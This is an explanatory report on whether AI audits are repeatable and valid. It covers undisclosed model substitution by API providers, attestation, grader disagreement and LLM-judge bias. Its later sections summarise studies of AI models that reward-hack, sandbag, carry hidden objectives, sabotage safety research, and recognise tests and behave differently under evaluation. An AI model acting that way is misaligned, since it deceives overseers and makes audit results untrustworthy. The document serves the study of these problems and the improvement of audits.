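Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and all but three affected openly available models, whose users might have expected more stability. They couldn't confirm what had happened. They had contacted four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

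Many services don't reveal probabilities. To detect changes in these, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use the near-ties between tokens described in the previous section. They try short prompts at temperature zero until they find some that don't always produce the same first token. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks such a tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing. They prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes ever easier to detect with a tied prompt and ever harder with any other.

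Over 23 days, lasting changes were found on eight of 53 endpoints. One matched a public announcement by the provider Together AI that it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with twice as many parameters. A customer who had audited the old model and missed the announcement would have been using the new one under the old name. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin calls on providers to disclose every change to their models or infrastructure so that customers can check whether it affects them.

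Frequent monitoring produces false alarms. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 a year on an endpoint that never changed. To limit them, Chauvin and colleagues, in the log-probability study, reported a change only if S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a service from Project VAIL, where most of the paper's authors work. The service adds up the evidence from successive checks and reports a change when the total passes a threshold. In trials, it detected a new model, version, number format or serving program at the first check after the change.

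The service also found large differences between companies offering the same model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, nearly every check of the version hosted by DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the version hosted by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no changes. In December, another provider, Parasail, confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed, which explained another alarm. That alarm correctly detected a change, but customers may not have noticed any difference.

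| Test | What the auditor needs | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Answers from a trusted copy, or from the same service at an earlier date | Less than $1 per audit | 8-bit versions, when comparing characters |
| Rank-based test | A trusted copy of the weights, so only open models | 100 queries to the service and 10,000 to the copy | 8-bit versions |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities, which 23% of reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter return | $0.14 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices | LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that alters the weights very little |
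| Near-tie prompts | A visible first token, which some reasoning models hide | $2.20 a year on the same basis | Changes to endpoints with no near-ties, about a quarter of those tested |
| Stability Monitor | Text answers | 800 short requests per check | Small changes in temperature, which took 18 checks to detect |

Customers who buy through an intermediary have even less reason to trust the model's name. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten gateways, companies that resell access to several developers' models. They trained a classifier for each model on answers from its official service. The GPT-5 classifier recognised 97% of the official answers, but only 13% of the answers that one gateway sold as GPT-5. Five of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5 scored 89% or more. A low score doesn't prove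 that a gateway substituted another model, since it might have changed the model's instructions or settings instead, but a score of 13% would be hard to explain that way.

### What a determined provider can hide

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how well such tests work when a provider is trying to cheat. The simplest way to cheat is to use a compressed version of the right model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the answers of four models from those of their compressed, 8-bit versions, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. The same kind of classifier is about 98% accurate at distinguishing entirely different models. Standard benchmarks were little help either. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the original Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and the compressed version 77.8%.

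A provider can also substitute the model on only some requests, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, sending a fifth of the requests to an 8-bit version reduced the MMD test's detection rate to about its false-alarm rate. If the auditor uses well-known benchmark questions, the provider can recognise them and send only those to the genuine model.

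Auditors can't confirm that a system is unchanged by requiring its answers to match the audited model's word for word. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts at temperature zero to several commercial services and to their own copies of the models, and the answers never matched exactly. A test strict enough to catch every substituted model would also flag honest providers.

*API-TAIL* (2026) partly addresses dilution by looking for individual answers that are very unusual for the advertised model, instead of measuring the average. A provider that sometimes uses a cheaper model will produce a few such answers, whereas an honest provider's undocumented settings, such as its temperature or a penalty on repeated words, tend to shift all of its answers together. The test detected low rates of substitution with a small number of queries.

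A substitution that these tests miss could still change an audit's result, because the tests mostly use general prompts and an audit may depend on a few unusual ones. In the fairness audits described in the first section, running a model in a compressed format was enough to turn a fail into a pass.

Log-probability tracking has a more basic limitation for the bank's chatbot. If the bank relaxes the filter that blocks requests for help with fraud, the tracking won't detect the change, because the model behind the filter is the same and will respond to the letter "x" as before. To catch this, monitoring has to include some of the auditor's own fraud requests.

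Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using two sets of questions to check this without revealing the whole test. The auditor would publish one set, which anyone could use to repeat the check, and keep the other private, replacing some of its questions from time to time. If results on the public set stay the same while results on the private set change, the provider has probably adapted its system to the public questions.

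### Proof from the provider's side

With the provider's help, an auditor can get much stronger evidence. In attestation, the provider's own hardware produces a signed statement of what it is running:

1. The provider loads the model and its serving software into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that protects them from tampering.
2. The hardware signs a report that identifies exactly what is inside, much as a hash identifies a file. The report also vouches for a digital key held in the sealed environment.
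3. The sealed environment uses that key to sign every answer.
4. The auditor, who kept the report from the day of the audit, checks that today's answers come from an environment with the same contents.

A matching attestation proves that a particular combination of software and weights produced the answer, but not that the combination is safe. It also doesn't cover components outside the sealed environment. If the bank's fraud filter runs on a separate machine, the bank can relax the filter and the attestation will still match.

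The auditor no longer has to trust the provider's daily conduct, but does have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Ristea and Mavroudis add that the provider must set the system up correctly, and that attestation doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation infrastructure. The auditor also needs to know what the codes in the report stand for. Cai and colleagues think this requires open-source serving software and a way to verify the codes for the weights.

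The sealed environment seems to slow a model only modestly. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B, a small model, on one NVIDIA processor with 64 simultaneous requests, the environment reduced total output by 2.9% and delayed the first token by 16%. With a single request, output fell by 15%. They didn't measure the slowdown for a model that spans many processors. Ristea and Mavroudis expect engineering to be a larger burden than the slowdown, because AI companies don't yet have the systems to manage the keys.

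Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics rather than trust in the hardware. At the time of the audit, the provider publishes a commitment to the model, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each later answer, the provider generates a proof that the committed weights, applied to the customer's input, produce that output. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights.

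An auditor who uses this method has to trust only the cryptography and the original check that the commitment belonged to the audited model, not the chip maker or the provider. But Chauvin and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is too slow for live conversations with a chatbot. A regulator could perhaps demand proofs for a random sample of answers, as long as the provider had to commit to every answer before learning which ones the regulator would pick.

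### When an audit conclusion should expire

Ristea and Mavroudis argue that a certificate should remain valid as long as the deployed system is the one the auditor certified, and that a changed system needs a new certificate. If nobody can tell whether the system has changed, the auditor has to repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every use of the system as possibly uncertified.

Their rule is too strict if every change to the configuration counts. A broken machine at Parasail would have cancelled an audit, and one of GPT-4.1 might have lapsed within minutes. It makes more sense to ask whether a change could affect what the auditor concluded. For the bank's chatbot, the parties could agree on rules like these before the audit begins:

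| Event | What happens to the conclusion |
|---|---|
| The provider's label changes, but the provider confirms that the weights, prompts, filters and settings haven't | It stands, and the auditor records the new label |
| The provider changes the hardware or the number format | The auditor reruns part of the test; any finding close to its limit lapses until a full retest |
| The bank or the developer changes the weights, system prompt, filters or tools | It lapses for every criterion that the change could affect |
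| Monitoring detects a change that nobody will explain | The auditor suspends it until a retest |
| The bank moves to another host or buys through a gateway | It doesn't carry over without attestation or a successful comparison with the audited system |
| Nothing happens | It expires on the date in the report |

A partial rerun needs enough requests to reliably detect a change in the system. If the chatbot's rate of harmful answers had risen from 2% to 10%, a rerun of 20 fraud requests would produce no harmful answers about one time in eight. With 100 requests, that would almost never happen.

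Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities and detected 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, which gives a rough idea of how soon a certificate should expire. If changes arrive at random at that rate, an endpoint has about a 19% chance of at least one change in three months and a 58% chance in a year, so a one-year certificate would probably outlast the configuration it describes. The rate ranged from none at OpenAI to 2.2 a year at Fireworks, and it leaves out small shifts and most changes to filters. Three months therefore seems a sensible limit for a service that offers no attestation, and an auditor could allow longer for one that does. Even an attested system needs an expiry date, because fraudsters will keep inventing requests that the auditor never tried.

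## How much does the result depend on who, or what, does the judging?

Even if a chatbot hasn't changed since its audit, two teams reading the same answers may count different numbers of harmful ones, because a person or a model has to judge the answers, and judges differ. In the bank example, the auditor's own grader counted four harmful answers the first time and 13 a week later.

### Two assessors with the same evidence

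In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) tried to remove as much judgement as possible from security audits. An assessor looks through a project's files for evidence of each security control and scores the control from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). Fixed rules then turn the scores into risk levels. They proved that the rules always give an answer and never raise a risk level when a control gets stronger.

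People still have to choose the scores. To see how much that matters, a second assessor independently rescored 15 controls in each of two open-source projects, KServe and vLLM. The assessor worked from the same frozen versions of the code and could use only the files on a fixed list. The table counts how often each combination of scores occurred.

| | B gave 0 | B gave 1 | B gave 2 | B gave 3 | Total |
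|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A gave 0** | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| **A gave 1** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| **A gave 2** | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| **A gave 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | 12 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 30 |

The assessors gave the same score to 18 of the 30 items, a raw agreement of 60%. Their scores were within one level of each other on 29 items (97%).

Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, because both assessors gave a lot of zeros. If each had handed out the same scores in a random order, they would have matched on about 32% of items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

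κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.60 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.41

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This version counts a disagreement of one level the same as a disagreement of three. Weighted versions give partial credit for near misses, and for the same scores they give a kappa of 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily they penalise large gaps.

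Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, instead compares the observed disagreement, Dₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ. It also works with more than two judges and with missing scores. For this table, alpha is 0.42 if all disagreements count equally and 0.73 if each counts in proportion to the square of the gap between the two scores. An auditor could therefore truthfully report either 97% agreement or a kappa of 0.41 for these 30 pairs of scores.

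Raw agreement is especially misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two graders each find four harmful answers among the bank's 200, with no overlap. Both report a 2% failure rate, and they agree on 192 answers, or 96%. Their kappa is −0.02, slightly worse than chance. For a test like this, it also helps to report how often the graders agreed on the answers that at least one of them flagged, which here is zero out of eight.

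### Documented or enforced?

Huang and colleagues found that the assessors disagreed mostly in cases where a project described a control in its documentation but had no separate file to prove it. For example, a project might say that it scans its code for vulnerabilities but have no automatic check that enforces this. The only gap of more than one level was on KServe's vulnerability scanning, which one assessor scored 0 and the other scored 2.

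To settle disputes, both assessors looked at the evidence again and kept the lower score if it was still ambiguous. This is a sensible rule for an audit because it makes the project prove that its controls work, but it also makes the result stricter without showing which assessor was right.

These disagreements may affect the final risk levels more than Huang and colleagues expect. They predict little effect because nearly all the disagreements were within one level. But in seven of the 12, one assessor gave a 0 and the other didn't, and the paper's rules rate an attack as maximally feasible whenever a core defence is at 0. The disagreements would also matter if a control needed a 2 to pass, because the assessors would pass 10 and 11 of the 30 but disagree about five. The exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight, since they come from one pair of assessors and two projects, but company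 auditors will recognise the dispute over documented controls.

### Agreement isn't accuracy

Two judges can agree because they make the same mistake. In the governments' joint exercises, an LLM judge passed harmful answers because they opened with a warning. A second judge that made the same mistake would have passed them too.

Rerunning one judge doesn't show whether other judges would agree with it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental coach, cites earlier work in which two small judge models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores differed two to four times as much between judge models as between repeated runs of one judge, so an auditor who only reran the same judge would miss the larger source of variation.

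### Strict and lenient judges

Many differences between LLM judges are differences in strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from four developers mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models looked almost interchangeable by the usual test, with each model's scores correlating with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. But the harshest and most generous models were 219 points apart. Correlation shows whether two judges put the essays in a similar order, so it can't reveal that one of them marks everything lower. On a set of English essays, Sunkavalli found that the models' strictness varied 8 to 15 times as much as that of trained human raters.

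Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found a similar pattern in a task with right and wrong answers. They gave ten models 600 answers to very difficult exam questions, along with the correct answers, and asked which of the 600 were right. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average, but they made opposite kinds of mistakes. On 124 answers where the judges were nearly unanimous, every mistake by Gemini 3.7 Flash was to pass a wrong answer, while every mistake by GPT-5.5 was to reject a right one. (Another Gemini model had written the answers, so Gemini may have favoured its own family.) The accuracy figure calls for some caution because they settled most of the correct verdicts by a near-unanimous vote of the judges themselves.

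A small error rate like this can change the result of an audit. A judge that is right about 96.5% of the bank's 200 answers makes seven mistakes. If all seven are false alarms, it reports 11 harmful answers instead of four, or 5.5%, and the chatbot fails its 5% limit. A judge that errs only towards leniency would report at most four, and the chatbot would pass.

Lenient judges may be the more common problem in some fields. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five LLM judges were systematically more generous than human experts.

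Judges also change over time. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and strictness shifted in all five, by as much as 133 points. If an auditor repeats last year's test with this year's judge, an unchanged chatbot could appear to have become much safer or more dangerous. The old judge may also no longer be available, as happened with one of Sunkavalli's judges partway through the study.

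### When a model runs the whole audit

In automated auditing, a model also designs and runs the tests. Petri, a widely used tool, involves three models. The auditor creates a situation and writes the user's messages and any tool results. The target, which is the model under test, responds. The judge then reads the transcript and scores how strongly the target showed the behaviour of interest. This is much cheaper than hiring people to try to provoke bad behaviour, but the auditor doesn't follow a fixed script, so the target may face a different test each time.

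In *Audit tools of the trade* (October 2026), Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues reported how much the results can depend on what the auditor model has to read. They used two auditor models and two targets, with 20 runs for nearly every combination, and a panel of three judges scored each run from 1 to 10. One of the behaviours was reward hacking, which here meant cheating on coding tasks that could not be completed honestly.

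When Grok 4.5 audited a copy of itself, the copy's average score for reward hacking was 4.8. The score fell to 1.3 when the auditor could also browse a real codebase for inspiration, and rose to 9.1 when it could instead read records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark. The target was the same model throughout, so a reader who saw only one score could conclude that it almost never cheats or that it nearly always does.

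The records raised the score for all four combinations of auditor and target. Slater and colleagues got most of the same increase by supplying only the benchmark's abstract, so the auditor was probably learning what kind of cheating to look for rather than the target's weaknesses. The effect of the records disappeared when the researchers described reward hacking in different words. Neither the records nor the abstract had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours the team tested, obeying harmful instructions and giving in to a user's bad ideas.

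The codebase result is harder to interpret because an earlier study didn't find it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave auditor models real codebases, instructions and tool descriptions. This raised their measure of how realistic the tests looked from 4.6% to 32.8%, without significantly changing the rate of reward hacking. Slater and colleagues reran the earlier study's scenarios with that study's materials. On Slater and colleagues' 10-point scale, scores fell in three of four combinations. With the earlier study's yes-or-no grading, the fall wasn't significant, possibly because yes-or-no grading misses smaller changes.

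Slater and colleagues suggest that a codebase might limit the auditor's creativity, or that the target might cheat less when a task looks real. (The next section covers models that recognise tests.) Someone looking for the worst a model can do should prefer the setup that scored 9.1, and someone estimating how often it cheats in ordinary work should prefer realistic tasks. Either way, the report has to include everything the auditor model was given.

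Human auditors' results also depend on their tools. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of 71 people, AI assistance more than tripled the share of their attempts that exposed a failure.

### Testing auditors against a known answer

It is impossible to tell whether auditors found what is wrong with a system if nobody knows what that is. One solution is to plant a fault and see whether auditors who don't know about it can find it. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four auditing teams discovered it.

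Four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, and a team can't try again once it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore tested AI agents on the same challenge, since they can start over as often as needed. A single agent, which tended to fixate on its first ideas, found the objective 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised the rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success. The researchers had also used this challenge to develop the agent, so it may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

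If a test contains only faulty models, an auditor who flags every model will never miss a fault. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, mixed normal models with ones that deliberately underperformed on tests. The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. With more access, they classified two correctly.

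The most recent of these exercises, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), tested people on a different kind of evidence, the complete records of AI safety experiments. A researcher produced 10 honest projects and 12 sabotaged ones. Twenty-five auditors then carried out 104 audits, with 90 minutes for each and help from AI. Given one sabotaged and one honest project, they rated the sabotaged one as more suspicious about 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They fully identified only 17% of the planted flaws. The best AI auditor, Claude Fable 5.1, rated the sabotaged project as more suspicious 73% of the time and fully identified 32% of the flaws. The strongest models probably outperform people here, but with only ten research questions, the difference could still be due to chance.

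False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. Half of the projects in the study were supposed to be sabotaged, and the auditors knew it. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the projects auditors flagged would really be sabotaged.

The results of these exercises depend on who planted the fault and how, so they don't measure an auditor's general ability. One person did all the sabotage in this study. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, the automated investigator's success rate, averaged over its tools, ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers had trained the models to have and conceal their hidden behaviours. Real faults may be easier or harder to find than the planted ones in either study. Even so, an audit firm that had never caught a planted fault would have little basis for concluding from a clean report that a system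 has no faults.

### What helps

Written scoring rules are the easiest remedy, and they work best when they cover borderline cases. Huang and colleagues' assessors had a written description of every score and still differed on 40% of items. A rule that a documented but unenforced control can score at most 1 might have prevented several of those disagreements.

Rules for LLM judges can also change how strict they are without making them more accurate. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's exam test, detailed instructions reduced the share of mistakes that were wrongful passes from 81.3% to 52.4%, but accuracy barely changed. Detailed instructions were more useful for rating how toxic a sentence is, which is more a matter of opinion, and reduced the judges' average bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Two teams that want the same result therefore need to use the same wording in their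 instructions.

**Using several judges** can cancel out their individual biases. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged the scores from three different models, the result was 35–37% closer to human ratings. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether a model had solved a science problem properly or taken a shortcut. A single judge agreed with experts 71.6% of the time, and panels 75–78%. The gain is modest, and combining judges can't remove a bias that most of them share. If four judges in five are too lenient, their majority vote probably will be too.

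Disagreement within a panel can still be informative. In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) asked five older models to judge from a final screenshot whether an agent had completed its task. The models disagreed more on harder sets of tasks, and Sumyk and Kosovan suggest treating disagreement as a sign that the judges need more evidence. An auditor could send the disputed cases to a person.

**Calibration on known cases** deals with shared bias directly. The auditor gives the judge some answers that experts have already graded and measures two things: s, the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f, the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. If the judge flags a share q of the answers in the audit, the estimated true rate is

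p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the judge flags 2% of the bank's answers. If it catches half of the harmful ones and never flags a harmless one, the true rate of harmful answers is about 4%. If it catches 80% but wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the true rate is about 1.3%.

Sunkavalli found that calibrating a judge on 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that calibration can remove. In the worst case, the share of essays that a judge wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%. Calibration corrects for consistent harshness, but it can't fix verdicts on individual essays. It also has to be repeated when the judge changes. Sunkavalli detected four of the five shifts between versions by rescoring 20 essays.

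The known cases also have to resemble the ones in the audit. After Ren and colleagues tuned their panel on expert-labelled solutions, it found 76% of the shortcuts in mathematics but only 44% of those in chemistry. It flagged nearly as many solutions as the experts did (32.4% against 35.2%) but found only 61% of the shortcuts overall, so about a third of its flags were wrong. Comparing only the totals would have made the panel look much more accurate than it was.

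A second auditor costs the most, but may find faults that the first never considered. Shenoy and colleagues gave auditors one point for fully identifying a planted flaw and half a point for partly identifying it. A single audit scored 21.9% on average. Taking the better result from two audits raised this to 33.9%, and pooling all three to six audits of each project raised it to 47.0%, with about half of the flaws still undetected.

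Those figures hold only if somebody can pick the right diagnosis out of the auditors' suggestions, many of which were wrong. This is fairly easy for a chatbot test, because a third person can read the disputed answers. When the dispute is about a suspected hidden fault, the two auditors may need to agree in advance on an experiment that would show who is right.

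## Can a repeatable audit still give the wrong answer?

Two auditors can use the same questions and a well-calibrated judge, get the same number every time, and still both be wrong. Their questions may have little to do with what happens when people use the system.

A test is reliable if it gives consistent results when people repeat it. It is valid if its results support the conclusion that people draw from them. In the bank example, the auditor's formally worded requests got usable help with fraud 2% of the time, and the consumer group's slang got it 11% of the time. Suppose real fraudsters write in slang, so 11% is the rate that matters. Part of the auditor's error is due to chance. With 200 requests, the standard error is about one percentage point, and it shrinks as the auditor adds requests. The other part is a bias of nine points from asking the wrong questions, which doesn't shrink.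 The typical size of the total error is

√(bias² + standard error²)

This error is 9.05 points with 200 requests and 9.00 with 20,000. Making a hundred times as many requests would narrow the confidence interval to a tenth of its width but barely reduce the error.

### Measuring the wrong thing

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. One problem they describe is reusing questions from school exams. Examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy when students can't use calculators, so a model's score on these questions is a poor guide to how it handles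 larger numbers.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for this problem by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. But rankings from safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often correlated only weakly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social bias, were closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark reported for recent commercial models, according to Desai and colleagues. A developer might therefore improve its bias score by making its model better at reasoning, and every laboratory that reran the test would get the same higher score.

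The usual remedy is to define the harm precisely before writing questions. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part of a broad concept separately, choosing tasks that represent the whole range, and checking whether unrelated skills affect the score. The bank's auditor could take requests from records of real fraud attempts and ask fraud investigators whether the chatbot's answers would have helped.

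This is harder for vaguer harms, because there is often no trusted test to compare a new one with. Desai and colleagues point out that two bias tests may disagree because one is flawed or because they define bias in different, equally legitimate ways. Of the benchmark papers that defined their subject, 47.8% used a contested definition. Experts also don't agree closely on how well a benchmark is designed. When Bean and colleagues had 46 papers reviewed twice, the reviewers' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52. An auditor can at least explain why the chosen measure fits the harm, since the TikTok audits showed how much the choice of metric can matter.

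### Passing a test that everyone knows

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected the official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory test was repeatable, so another laboratory following the same procedure would also have passed the cars. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Road tests are less repeatable because traffic and weather vary, but in this case they were much more valid.

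An AI company can get a misleading pass without doing anything so deliberate. Suppose the bank's chatbot fails on 12 of 200 published requests, or 6%, and the bank adjusts it until it refuses those 12. Neither the next auditor nor the regulator will find any failures when they rerun the 200 requests. If the adjustment doesn't carry over to other requests, fraudsters will still get help about 6% of the time. Developers can also train on test questions by accident, because they collect training text from the web, where people publish benchmarks.

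Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, and they also want audit criteria protected against gaming. Sharing the questions serves the first aim but undermines the second. Auditors have four main options:

| Test set | What another team can repeat | How a company could still prepare | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | The whole test | Train on the questions or block them | Scores become less informative as the questions spread |
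| Hidden | Nothing, unless the auditor shares the questions in confidence | Save the questions when they reach its servers | Outsiders can't tell whether the questions are any good |
| Rotating, with some questions replaced each round | Past rounds, once the auditor publishes the retired questions | Look for patterns in the retired questions | A harder new set can make an unchanged system look worse |
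| Freshly generated by a published method | The method, with different questions | Train on questions made by the same method | The method may produce unnatural or faulty questions |

A rotating set of questions is probably the best compromise for regular audits. The auditor can run the old and new questions on the same version of the system, which shows how much of any difference in scores comes from the questions. The auditor could also publish a hash of the hidden question file on the day of the test and release the file when the certificate expires. Anyone could then confirm that these were the original questions, although it might be too late to rerun them on the original system.

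Researchers at OpenAI have tried using real conversations as a source of fresh questions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed and cut each one off after a user message. A newer model wrote the next reply, another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the results with the rates after release.

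For the kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right in seven of the 13. But for GPT-5.4, the method's overall forecasts of the rates were no better than assuming that the rates hadn't changed since the previous model.

The method also has two drawbacks for audits. Outsiders can't repeat a test that uses private conversations, and when Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older chats instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The method will also usually miss rare disasters, because a sample of a million conversations would probably not include a failure that happens once in ten million.

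### Testing a system that customers don't use

A provider may replace an audited model later, but the audited system can also differ from the one in use from the start. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products. The models were also told in their instructions that they had no internet access, which was false because of a misconfiguration.

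Testing a model without its safeguards is a sensible way to find out what it might do if they fail. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it had studied in depth. Even if the results were repeatable, a report on only the unguarded model would therefore overstate the risk from an ordinary customer's account, and a report on only the guarded product would understate the risk from staff or outside partners who use the model without the filters.

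The remedy is to test both configurations and report the results separately. This costs more, and auditors can't test every combination of instructions, tools and filters that customers use. They also can't easily tell which differences matter. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had done a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

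OpenAI traced most of its largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live service. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI had full access to its own service and still did not match the two perfectly, so an outside auditor should expect similar trouble.

### When the model recognises the test

Language models can often recognise a test without anyone having intended it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 98.9–100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, depending on the type, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It recognised private tests almost as reliably as public ones, so keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this problem. The clues were often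 in the format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

Recent models often consider, without being asked, whether they are being tested, though a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, reports that in 96% of runs of one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

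Developers report similar behaviour in their system cards, the documents that describe a model and its safety tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, tools for reading the model's internal signals suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figure for the earlier Mythos 5.1 was 35%. The news site Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research, which looked only at what OpenAI's models wrote, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes research showing that Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can recognise tests too.

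These percentages can't be used to rank the models because they measure different things. Even the fall from 43% to 16% could mean either that the newer model suspects tests less often or that it suspects them just as often but writes about it less.

An audit can mislead if a model behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). This was a few days' work on one task, chosen because it seemed likely to show an effect, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

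Models don't always behave better in tests, though. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for had a large one. Naming the wrong purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from naming the right one. This may help explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour.

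An auditor can't correct for a model recognising tests by adding a few points to the failure rate, because the error could go either way. Suppose an auditor runs 500 tests on a model and sees no harmful behaviour. The exact 95% interval for the failure rate extends to only 0.7%. But if in 96% of the runs the model considered that it might be in a test, only 20 runs remain, and no failures in 20 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%. This calculation is pessimistic because it treats the other 480 runs as worthless, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave normally. Unless there is evidence that it does, the auditor shouldn't claim that the failure rate is at most 0.7%.

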